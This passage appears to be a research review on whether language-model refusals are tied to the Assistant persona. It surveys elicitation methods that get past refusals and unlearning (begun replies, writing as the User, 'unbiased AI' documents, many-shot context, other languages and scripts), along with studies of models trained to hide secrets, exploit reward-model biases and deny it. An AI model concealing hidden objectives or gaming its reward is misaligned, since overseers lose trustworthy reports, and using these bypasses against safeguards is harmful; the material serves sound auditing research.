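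Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's pre-trained version on the same replies, they found nearly the same main directions. Steering pre-trained models towards the Assistant made them describe themselves more often as people in helpful professions, such as therapists and consultants. These results support the claim that post-training refines characters the model already had.

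The study also shows that refusals depend partly on which character the model is playing. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. That rose to between 65% and 89% when a prompt first assigned them a character likely to comply. Steering is a cleaner test because it leaves the text unchanged, whereas these prompts change the wording as well as the character. Steering the models towards the Assistant made harmful answers significantly less common. Lu and colleagues also stopped the models' internal states from falling below a set point on the axis, which cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic, several of whose researchers took part in the study, gives a figure of roughly 50% in its own summary.

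These results are about willingness to help with harm, so they don't apply directly to denials of knowledge. Steering the models towards the Assistant mostly made them give harmless answers, and open refusals rose only slightly. The character directions also explain just 19% to 34% of the variation in internal states during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the reply. That is compatible with a block that responds to the subject, whichever character is speaking.

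A model can also drift away from the Assistant character without anyone asking for another one. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code and drifted away when users shared emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. A tester who rewords a question may therefore also change which character answers, even if the chat format still labels the reply as the Assistant's.

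### Refusal outside the Assistant's turns

Marks and colleagues report two cases in which the model still refused when it wasn't writing as the Assistant, which suggests that refusal doesn't belong strictly to that character. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, without any chat formatting, and the model always changed the subject.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a User's turn. The User flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes, such as a probability problem, and one it strongly dislikes, and the text breaks off just before the result. In one version, 88% of the model's continuations gave the outcome that selects the task it likes, and 1% gave the other outcome. The bias appeared across 50 variants, while the pre-trained version of the model typically split the probability about evenly. Preferences shouldn't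 affect a coin flip, and the User has no reason to share the Assistant's, so the Assistant's preferences had evidently affected the User's turn.

Post-training also adds some new mechanisms to a model. Researchers can break a model's internal state down into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept, and compare them before and after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which under 1% of the features were new. New features in such studies often relate to refusal, false information or the chat format. A new refusal feature could be an extension of the Assistant's character or the beginnings of a filter, and Marks and colleagues say they don't have a good way to tell which.

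They offer three readings of the coin and the weapons document. The model itself may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, a view they call the shoggoth, after a fictional monster that wears the Assistant as a mask. Or the model may have learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. The third reading is persona leakage, in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps in every character it plays.

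The readings suggest different results when a tester asks other characters for a denied fact. Under leakage, a reporter would share some of the Assistant's reluctance and give the fact less often than an unaffected reporter but more often than the Assistant, so persona-bound refusal would be a matter of degree. If the model is telling convenient stories, it might have something interrupt the reporter before the fact comes out. If the model itself prefers to keep the fact hidden, switching characters would help reveal it only where that preference is weak.

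These exceptions involve the kind of content that developers work hardest to block. DeepSeek-R1 readily produced censored history in a plain document, but Sonnet 4.5 never continued the weapons instructions. Although the models and their training differ too much for a strict comparison, the contrast suggests that a block can cover many more characters for some subjects than for others. If a model fails to produce hazardous knowledge as many different characters, that may therefore be only weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

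## Experiments that change who is speaking

A direct way to test whether a refusal belongs to the Assistant is to have the model write someone else's lines. Before the persona selection model, Samuel Marks and colleagues suggested in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that a model may reveal more when it writes the User's side of a conversation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues explain that fine-tuning teaches secrecy through examples in which the Assistant keeps the secret, so the habit may attach to the Assistant and not carry over to the User.

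Later results conflict. Cywiński and colleagues found that having the model write as the User exposed two kinds of secret almost every time. Casademunt and colleagues, who count the 2025 auditing paper among the earlier successes, found that the same technique made censored models less accurate.

### Models with a known secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret while hiding it. One model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another receives an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal it. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or in a second version to a man, while claiming to have no information about the user's gender. Only the gender model issues denials in this report's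 sense, while the word model openly refuses.

The researchers trained the gender model on only 500 examples that depended on the user's gender and 225 that taught it to hide that gender, mixed with a much larger amount of unrelated chat. They then checked that it had learned the gender, using 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on it. The original model scored near chance, and the trained one did about as well as a model that had been told the gender outright.

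A smaller model acted as the auditor. It saw one question designed to extract the secret, along with the reply, and had to guess the secret. In some trials it also saw the output of an elicitation technique. In one technique, which this report calls a begun reply, the researchers wrote the opening words of the Assistant's reply as if the Assistant had agreed to answer, and let the model continue. In another, they wrote a turn in which the Assistant declines, began the User's next turn, and had the model finish it in the User's voice.

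| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply only | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary reply and a begun Assistant reply | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Ordinary reply and a begun User turn | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

The figures for the encoded instruction are similarity scores for the best of five guesses, so they are not strictly success rates.

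The gender result is convincing because the researchers averaged over a female and a male version. If the model simply tended to write female users, the auditor would do well on one version and badly on the other, averaging about 50%. The encoded instruction is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge because it was in the prompt and the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. The technique only had to overcome the model's tendency not to write out the decoded text.

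Moving from a begun Assistant reply to a begun User turn gained less than three percentage points in every setting, as the last two rows of the table show. Most of the improvement came while the Assistant was still officially speaking. The speaker's label therefore made little difference, although these results are often taken as support for the idea that secrecy belongs to the Assistant. An Assistant that has started to disclose a secret may already be a different character from one that keeps it, or the opening words may simply carry the model past the point where it would normally refuse. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

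The exact wording mattered much more. In preliminary tests on the gender model, success rates for ten openings to the Assistant's reply ranged from 45% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Cywiński and colleagues tried many openings and used the best one in the main test.

### Why the secret word resisted

The word model rarely refused when it had to continue a reply that had already been started. It usually gave a wrong word instead, sometimes "secret" itself. So the opening got the model to name something, but not "gold".

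Cywiński and colleagues noticed that the model occasionally gave the right word in another language, so they tested 20 languages. Asking for the word in another language didn't work on its own, because the model kept refusing, and neither did writing the whole question in another language. But the success rate was much higher when they asked for the word in another language and also started the model's reply for it.

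Training had probably taught the model both to withhold the secret and to avoid one particular English word. Starting the model's reply for it overcomes the reluctance to disclose, but the English word remains improbable. The model still declines to disclose the secret in another language, even though it no longer has to produce the English word. Each technique therefore looks useless alone. Cywiński and colleagues consider the block on the word an artifact of the guessing game, in which the model gave hint after hint about a word it never wrote.

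That block resembles the filter in the Olympics thought experiment, since it also affected the User's turns. The User's voice may also have done so badly here because the User in a guessing game isn't supposed to know the answer. In the training conversations, users guess "diamond", "platinum" and "copper", and the right word never appears. A model that writes a realistic User should therefore often guess wrong, even if nothing blocks the word. But a User knows their own gender and has no reason to hide it. Changing the speaker can help only if the new speaker would plausibly know the fact.

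### Censored models and ninety questions

Artificial secrets are limited as evidence because training a model on a few hundred examples of secrecy may create a much shallower block than a commercial developer's training does. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Chinese models that their developers had already censored.

They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their techniques and the other 90 for the test. Because they scored a refusal above a falsehood, the selection favored questions that drew false answers. Only 6% of Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers on the test were refusals, so the study is stronger evidence about false statements than about denials.

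To get reference facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another model judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. The judging model then checked which facts each censored model stated or contradicted.

The table gives the percentage of reference facts that each model conveyed in ten answers combined. A fact counts if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The researchers tried only the two most promising prompting techniques on the three larger models.

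| Model | Ordinary answers | Begun Assistant reply | Begun User turn | "Unbiased AI", no chat format | Assistant after 16 sample exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 60.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 77.4% | 53.6% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | – | – | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | – | – | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | – | – | 80.5% | 67.2% |

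Writing as an unbiased AI in a plain document worked on every model. It also raised Qwen3-32B's score for the accuracy and completeness of single answers from 42.8 to 62.9 out of 100. Writing as the User lowered that score to 37.9. The unbiased AI's answers were longer, which gave them more chances to mention a fact but also more room for mistakes. Length therefore can't explain why the share of answers that contradicted a reference fact fell from 37% to 17%.

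This technique replaces the chat format and the Assistant, but it also adds a censored sample answer, labeled as such in the document. The sample makes it nearly explicit what kind of answer should come next, so the gain doesn't show which change led the model to reveal the knowledge.

### Recoveries in which the Assistant keeps speaking

The last column of the table is the best evidence against the idea that the refusal depends only on the persona. The researchers inserted 16 exchanges before the censored question, in which the Assistant correctly answers general-knowledge questions. The model had written these answers itself, and none concerned topics censored in China. The Assistant then answered the censored question in the usual chat format, and Qwen3-32B's score rose to 66.1, slightly higher than when it wrote as the unbiased AI.

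Random chat exchanges that had nothing to do with truthfulness also produced a marked improvement, so the examples may not have worked by making the Assistant a more honest character. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may have less effect when the context is full of earlier conversation, perhaps because that training mostly used single questions. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning points to another possible mechanism. It often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, which seemed to make the model treat the sensitive question as just another factual one. For Qwen3-32B, the benefit was smaller with 32 examples than with 16.

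Further training also recovered facts without changing the speaker. The researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations, unrelated to the censored topics, in which the user asks whether the Assistant's previous answer was honest and the Assistant replies truthfully. Ten answers from Qwen3-VL-8B together then contained 73.2% of the reference facts, up from 26.5%, and a single answer contained 52%, up from 14%. For Qwen3-32B, the ten-answer figure rose much less, from 68.8% to 77.3%.

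It isn't clear that the focus on honesty caused the improvement. Training on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, though not by as much. That benefit disappeared when Casademunt and colleagues had a DeepSeek model rewrite the Alpaca answers, which is evidence against the idea that almost any further training weakens the censorship. They suggest that the original answers may have passed on the outlook of the Western model that wrote them.

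The censored models could also recognize their own false answers. The researchers asked each model to judge the accuracy of answers it had written. When they presented the answers as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and wrongly flagged only 8% of its truthful ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of answer was 86%, compared with 92% for the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. When they instead used a follow-up question to ask Qwen3-32B whether it had just said anything inaccurate, the average fell to 75%.

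The contrast was much larger for Qwen3-VL-8B. It averaged 83% when judging answers it took to be another model's but only 34% when asked about its own, where guessing would give 50%. It called 21% of its untruthful answers inaccurate, and 52% of its truthful ones. The 52% has a standard error of almost nine points because there were few truthful answers to test, but the model clearly failed to admit most of its falsehoods.

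The Assistant gives the verdict in both versions, but the supposed author of the answer changes. If the topic had switched the model to a character like Bob, who sincerely doesn't know, that character should have judged badly in both cases. These results fit better with an Assistant that has the knowledge and uses it when the question isn't about its own conduct. However, the two questions also differed in wording and format, so authorship may not explain all of the difference.

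### Training a second speaker

Researchers can prompt a model to play an honest character without changing its weights. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) instead trained the honest character into the weights. They used a public copy of the model from the 2025 auditing paper, built on Llama 3.3 70B.

That model's secret concerns its own training. Post-training often uses a reward model, a program that grades answers, and the language model learns to write whatever earns a high grade. The 2025 team invented faults for such a grader, such as giving higher grades to answers that mention a country's population or ask German-speaking users for a tip. They trained the language model to exploit these faults and never admit it. Because the faults are fictional, an outsider has no reason to treat a stray population figure in an answer as evidence of anything.

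Dietz and colleagues added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could switch on and off. With the adapter off, the model answered as usual. They then switched it on and asked the model to review the answer and end with "pass" or "fail".

The training examples came from pairs of instructions for the same task, one neutral and one that pushed the model towards misconduct such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model reviews and was told which instructions had produced each answer. None of the examples contained the invented biases.

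| Reviewer of the biased model's answers | Affected answers flagged | Unaffected answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model, prompted only | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, prompted only | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The biased model with the trained persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The 46.1% is meant to measure how much a reviewer can detect from the text alone, since ordinary Llama has never learned about the biases. But ordinary Llama also lacked the persona training, so some of the 50-point gap could come from that training teaching the model to review more critically. A better comparison, which Dietz and colleagues don't report, would give ordinary Llama the same persona training and have it review the same answers.

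The persona's comments are better evidence than its verdicts. It often said it had included a detail because its reward model favored that detail, and in many cases it named a fictional Oxford study connected with the biases. When the researchers asked about its behavior in an empty conversation, it sometimes listed specific biases, including the German tips, even though there was no answer it could have inferred them from by reading carefully.

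*Did you lie?* reports that the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had no hidden objective, falsely admitted to hidden goals, concealment training or gaming evaluations on 17–27% of yes-or-no questions. A vague confession from such a model is therefore weak evidence, but the model is much less likely to list invented biases correctly by accident.

Models trained to report hidden behaviors can also be consistently wrong. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an adapter that other researchers had trained on many models to describe their hidden behaviors. In the cases where the adapter almost never reported the true behavior, it described a false one more than 95% of the time. Such a report would mislead an auditor who didn't already know the true behavior.

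### What the training adds

The first row of the table above shows that prompting wasn't enough to make the biased model confess. Some of the review instructions told it that its personality had changed and that it was now free of its training, but it still admitted nothing. Its developers had trained it not to confess, and that training evidently still affected a character introduced by a prompt.

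The adapter changes how the model computes the review, which a prompt can't do. It is trained on thousands of examples in which a certain speaker reports misconduct frankly, and with it the model also frankly reports misconduct that the examples didn't cover. In one version, Dietz and colleagues left out every topic related to exploiting a grader, and overall accuracy was still 96.0%, the same as for the best version that included those topics.

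Learning to report honestly may matter more to the method's success than having a separate personality do the reporting. The researchers also trained reviewers to respond to a demand from the user that didn't mention a changed personality. In their most accurate setup, the choice of instruction changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The study of censored models adapted data from this project to train the ordinary Assistant to be honest, and that training also uncovered hidden knowledge.

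It's also uncertain how far the persona's reports draw on what the original model was doing. In the most accurate version, the adapter is active while the model rereads the whole conversation, which changes the internal state the persona is supposed to report on. Dietz and colleagues tested a stricter version that leaves the original state unchanged and switches on the adapter only for the review. Overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 85% and 87%.

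Dietz and colleagues used a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, to estimate how much the persona relies on self-knowledge. After training it to review its own answers, they swapped the instructions that had produced those answers, so that an answer written under biased instructions appeared under neutral ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. They then repeated the experiment with a Gemma model trained to review answers written by Qwen. This model had no access to the reasons behind those answers, and its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, but they call the estimate approximate because the two sets of answers may differ in other ways.

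One limit of the method is that the persona was very bad at identifying made-up statistics unless its training had specifically covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, so an honest speaker would have nothing to confess.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also point out that reporting a learned behavior differs from recovering a suppressed fact. Methods for recovering facts assume that the model already states them sometimes. Self-reports don't rely on that assumption, because a model can have a habit without being able to describe it. The persona's success therefore doesn't show that the same training would make a model state a birthplace it had learned to deny. The honesty training on Qwen3-VL-8B is closer to the case of a suppressed fact.

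### Why the User's voice worked in one study and failed in another

In one study, the model could reveal the gender secret in the User's turn with a single word that any user could supply, but in the other it had to cover about 17 facts to score well on a question about Tibet. People who use chatbots seldom write in that much factual detail, and Qwen3-VL-8B's User turns were very short and hardly ever contained any facts. A short turn can therefore score badly on the Tibet test even if it gets past the block completely.

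Qwen3-32B usually finished the User's sentence and then went straight on to write the Assistant's reply, which was almost always still censored and often false. Its low score therefore partly measures the Assistant's replies, and it doesn't show that the User was equally reluctant, because the model wrote so little as the User. Casademunt and colleagues got the same result with User turns that didn't follow an earlier answer from the model.

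The way a model acquired its knowledge probably matters too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. Some learned the behavior from sample conversations and others from invented documents. An AI investigator then had up to ten guesses to identify each behavior. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most effective tools had the model write as the User or continue plain text, with another model supplying a variety of openings. Each raised the success rate above 50%.

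These tools helped most with the models that had learned from documents. That makes sense if those models learned the facts from text with no Assistant in it and learned only the secrecy from the Assistant's turns. A model that learned its behavior from sample conversations may have less to reveal when it writes as another character. The censored models presumably learned about Tiananmen from ordinary documents, so they should have been good candidates for these tools. They did reveal a great deal in plain text, which suggests that the problem was the choice of the User as speaker.

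The higher success rate doesn't always mean that the User disclosed a secret. One AuditBench model gives excessively positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When it wrote User messages, it introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher, because such people had appeared in its training. The investigator sent those messages back, and the Assistant became effusive. The messages had revealed a kind of user from the model's training, which gave the investigator a clue about when the unusual behavior would appear. Part of the gain also came from trying more prompts, since investigators given the simpler version of the tool didn't use it enough.

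### Which results isolate the speaker

To show that a refusal is tied to the persona, an experiment must change only the speaker and find that the model then reveals more. None of these experiments quite meets that standard. In the study of trained secrets, the closest comparison is between a begun Assistant reply and a begun User turn, and the User turn scored less than three points higher. In the censored models, the User turn scored lower than the Assistant reply, but that result is unreliable because the User turns were unfinished and very short.

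A smaller test by Casademunt and colleagues gives some evidence that the speaker matters. On their ten development questions, they tried three plain documents with no chat formatting. The model continued one as an unbiased AI and another as Claude. In the third, an author was demonstrating how to write an AI assistant's part, and the model continued as that assistant. The unbiased AI did best with both Qwen3 models, so the results depended on more than dropping the chat format. But the documents also framed the task differently, and only the one with the unbiased AI included a censored answer for contrast.

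A cleaner experiment would keep one of these documents fixed, including the question and the opening words of the answer, and change only the name of the character who answers. The two characters would need to be equally likely to know the fact and to answer fully. For a secret like the user's gender, the tester could run the same documents on the original model, which never learned it, as a control. If the Assistant character still withheld the fact and the other supplied it, that would be good evidence that the refusal depends on who is speaking.

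## Asking in another language or in other words

A tester can also keep the Assistant character and change the question. Suppose the Assistant denies a fact in English but states it when asked in Hindi, or in slightly different English. Unless the answer was a lucky guess, the training didn't remove the fact, and the denial doesn't depend only on which character is answering. Letting the model name the secret word in another language was part of how researchers got it to reveal the word in the guessing game.

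### How a fact can survive in another language

Multilingual models seem to do much of their processing in representations that their languages share. Early layers turn a question into a representation of its meaning, which is similar whether the question is in English or Chinese. Later layers turn the answer into words of one language. Training a model to forget something in English might damage the shared representation and make the fact harder to reach in every language. It might instead change only the steps that produce the English answer, leaving the fact available in Chinese.

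*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* tested how far forgetting spreads across languages by translating TOFU's questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers taught a Qwen model the facts in one language, then trained it to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer for two of the 200 authors, either in the same language or in a different one. The table gives scores out of 100 for those two authors, averaged over five choices of the pair. The questions are always in the language the model learned the facts in.

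| Facts taught in | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in the same language | In English | In Chinese | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | – | −7 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | – (0) | – | +6 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | −3 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −6 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −17 | – |

Training a model to deny the facts worked almost completely when it was done in the language the model had learned them in, but often did very little when it was done in another language. The model taught in Chinese kept its whole score after being trained in English to deny the facts. Training in English still had the widest effect overall, and it cut the Turkish score by more than half. Forgetting generally spread best between languages that share a script and family, and from languages well represented in the pre-training data.

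The Turkish result seems odd at first because the model taught in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions before unlearning, so it had hardly any English answers to unlearn. The researchers suggest that English questions reach the shared representation even when the model can't answer in English, so training on those questions can disturb a fact that the model expresses well only in Turkish.

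The paper also compared the model's internal states for the same question in different languages. In the early and middle layers, the states were about as similar after unlearning as before, and the differences appeared mainly in the later layers. This fits the idea that unlearning changed how the model expresses the facts more than how it finds them. But as the paper acknowledges, similar states don't prove that the model is retrieving the same fact. And in a separate analysis of Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning had clearly separated by layer 10.

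Steering gave stronger evidence that the facts were still there. The researchers made a second model forget some authors it was meant to keep, and recorded how this changed its internal states on English questions. They then subtracted that change from the first model's states. This restored about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model, and partly restored the facts in the other languages too. The correction came from different authors, so it couldn't have supplied the answers. However, the researchers tuned its strength on the forgotten facts, so the figures are the most this method could recover.

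Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describe an unlearning method that finds the part of a model's weights that a set of facts depends on and subtracts it. When they subtracted the part that several languages shared, the model forgot the facts in all of them. Subtracting the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

### Knowing a fact without being able to express it

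A wrong answer in German doesn't show that a model has forgotten a fact if it couldn't give the answer in German before unlearning. The Qwen model taught in English scored 11 on German questions before any unlearning. When the researchers asked in German but told it to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. It had understood the questions and knew the facts, but it couldn't produce the answers in German. Forgetting also tended to spread better between the language pairs for which switching the reply language helped more, with a correlation of 0.50.

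To check for this problem, a tester can ask the original model the same questions in the same language and count only the facts it gets right. The tester can also ask the unlearned model about facts it was supposed to keep. If it fails on those too, the cause is probably the language or general damage to the model.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, with 174 combinations of language and script. They trained three small models on facts from TOFU and a similar benchmark, making a separate copy of each model for each of 27 languages. They then unlearned the facts in the language each copy was trained in and tested it in the other languages.

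Their main measure is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, not the replies it writes. They fed the model the correct answer piece by piece, recorded the probability it assigned to each next piece, and compared the result with those of the original model and a retrained one. For example, if the average probability is 0.9 in the original model, 0.1 in the retrained model and 0.3 after unlearning, then unlearning has closed 75% of the gap. They stopped each run as soon as it had closed 95% of the gap in the language used for unlearning. This makes the methods comparable, because no method can appear more thorough just from longer training.

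| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | Gradient ascent with a retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closed in the language used for unlearning | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Gap closed with the question in another language, answer in the original one | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Gap closed with question and answer in another language | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% closed | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
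| Gap left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

Skow and colleagues conclude that fewer than 20% of the alternative routes closed as fully as the language used for unlearning. The facts may still have been hard to reach through the rest. Under the table's looser standard of 90%, the share of closed routes ranges from 18% for RMU to 71% for gradient ascent with a retain loss. The latter method averaged 110.5%, so it made the correct answers less probable than in a model that never learned them, which looks more like excessive suppression than thorough forgetting.

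With SimNPO and RMU, asking in a new language recovered little if the answer still had to be in the original language, and more if the answer could also be in the new one. We would expect this if unlearning mainly affected the production of words in one language. But the model had often learned little in the new language before unlearning. The lessons raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.82 when question and answer were in the language of the lessons, and by only 0.09 when both were in another. The researchers therefore left out routes with too little access to test, but some of the remaining percentages still describe small amounts of knowledge.

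Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found much less left to recover. They taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about events after its release, in ten languages at once. They paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, so a fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton. They then made the model unlearn the facts to be forgotten in one language at a time and had it write answers in all ten. This table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

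| Model | Forgotten facts, language used for unlearning | Forgotten facts, other languages | Kept facts, language used for unlearning | Kept facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Retrained | 7.4% | 7.4% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| NPO | 0.6% | 3.3% | 68.4% | 28.3% |
| SimNPO | 3.1% | 6.5% | 73.0% | 32.4% |

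Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages than in the one used for unlearning. But a retrained model gets 7.4% right by guessing or from related knowledge, and the average score in the other languages was no higher than that for any of their six methods.

Neither how the models learned the facts nor how the studies measured their knowledge is enough to explain the disagreement. Skow and colleagues mostly taught each copy in a single language, so its knowledge in the others was indirect, while Shao and colleagues taught all ten. The studies also used different measures, and a correct answer can become fairly probable without the model ever writing it. But Skow and colleagues also taught nine models in six languages each and unlearned the facts with SimNPO in English alone. These models still fully disclosed the forgotten facts in 55%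 of the answers they wrote.

A more likely explanation is that Shao and colleagues' unlearning went further and did more damage. Skow and colleagues stopped once the gap was nearly closed, but Shao and colleagues' methods pushed the scores below those of the retrained model. SimNPO also cut exact answers about the facts to be kept from 70% to 32% in the other languages, although it preserved them in the language used for unlearning. Accuracy on a multilingual reading test fell from 81% to 61%. Some of the apparent forgetting in other languages is therefore probably a general loss of the ability to answer. That loss can't explain all of it, because SimNPO left the kept facts about five times as easy to recover as the forgotten ones.

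Scores also vary widely between pairs of languages, which the averages don't show. When Shao and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain loss in Bengali and then asked in English, the replies scored 0.52 for overlap with the correct wording, compared with the retrained model's average of 0.21 across languages. With the two languages swapped, the score was 0.009. A single result like the one from Bengali to English is enough to refute a claim that the knowledge was removed, whatever the average.

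Forcing the model to reply in a different language from the question lowered the scores further, from 0.066 to 0.024 on average. Scores for the kept facts fell as well. Shao and colleagues' model had learned question and answer together in every language, so the forced switch only made the task harder. In the Qwen result, changing the reply language raised the score by 61 points because the model had learned the facts only in English and the instruction moved its reply into English.

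In Skow and colleagues' six-language models, unlearning in every language reduced full disclosure from 55% to 14% but raised the share of unreadable answers from 3% to 17%.

### Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23

Lizzo and Heck's results for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 come from an earlier study of theirs, which used TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese questions in Latin letters. Their score is a p-value from a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. A model passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference between the two models.

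| Unlearned in | Asked in | Llama 3 | Aya 23 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.315 | 0.215 |
| English | Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 | 0.177 |
| English | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.040 | – |
| English | Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 | – |
| English | Chinese | – | 0.046 | below 0.001 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.154 | 0.194 | – |
| Hindi | English | 0.002 | 0.008 | – |
| Hindi in Latin letters | English | 0.112 | 0.134 | – |

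The script seems to matter as much as the language. In the test, unlearning in English carried over to Hindi written in Latin letters but not to Hindi in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi carried over to English only when the Hindi was written in Latin letters.

A failed test shows only that the model differs from the one used for comparison, not that it could still state the facts. Damage to the model can also cause such a difference. Gradient ascent failed even in English, with a p-value of about 10⁻²², after reducing the model's general usefulness to zero. Damage could also explain part of the failure in Hindi, because unlearning in English cut Llama 3's usefulness score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28. Mixtral could barely use Chinese before unlearning, so its result there is hard to interpret. Lizzo and Heck's argument that a test in one language can't support a privacy claim still holds,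 since the test result changed with the language. But they tested only their own method across languages, and they didn't count recovered answers.

### Spelling and wording

Changing only the script is a particularly clean test, because the language, speaker and words stay the same. Skow and colleagues trained models to unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. For one question about an invented author's genre, the score for the correct answer fell from 0.54 to under 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in the usual Hindi script. The answer was in the usual script both times, so the training had affected little more than the response to one spelling of the question. The pattern held in both directions, on average across 16 runs with two models and two methods.

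Changes of wording within English had smaller effects. After unlearning, the name of another invented author scored 0.83 when the prompt began as a request and 0.62 when it was an ordinary question. Skow and colleagues compared many types of rewording and found that the correct answer was most probable in all three models when the question used a modal verb such as "could". But these versions beat other wordings 78% of the time before unlearning and 68% afterwards, so their lead doesn't show that unlearning missed them. Unlearning is slightly more likely to have missed versions that moved part of the question into a subordinate clause, since their success rate rose from 55% to 59%.

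Shao and colleagues found that rewording questions hardly helped the model recover forgotten facts. On average, the reworded questions scored between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher than the originals. But the model had learned every fact from a single wording, and new wordings also lowered its scores for kept facts, by up to 20.7 points. Rewording that makes it harder to reach facts the model still has is a poor way to find facts that training has suppressed. The figures also average three rewordings across many facts, so a few clear recoveries could go unnoticed.

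More importantly, neither study trained its models to say "I don't know". Their methods all make the correct answer less likely or scramble the model's internal state, so the models had learned no denial that rewording could bypass. Gu and colleagues found that rewording often does defeat "I don't know" training, and an experiment on public figures shows how much the format can matter for models trained that way.

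### Public figures and nine kinds of indirect question

Most of the facts above are ones that researchers had recently taught to the model. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, instead tested knowledge from pre-training, using 200 famous people such as Stephen King. They kept only questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, which ensured that it had something to forget. Some questions asked for a fact directly, some gave a sentence from Wikipedia with a blank to fill in, and almost 7,000 approached the fact indirectly in one of nine ways:

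- instructing the model to answer before asking the question
- adding words after the question that encourage it to agree
- asking it to play an expert, such as a historian or scientist
- offering several answers to choose from
- giving facts about the person and asking for the name
- replacing names or key terms with synonyms
- adding background information
- giving an example question and answer about the person
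- asking in French, German or Spanish

The table shows, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in Llama 3's replies. The researchers made the model unlearn one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people.

| Treatment | Fill in the blank | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
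| "I don't know" training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 |

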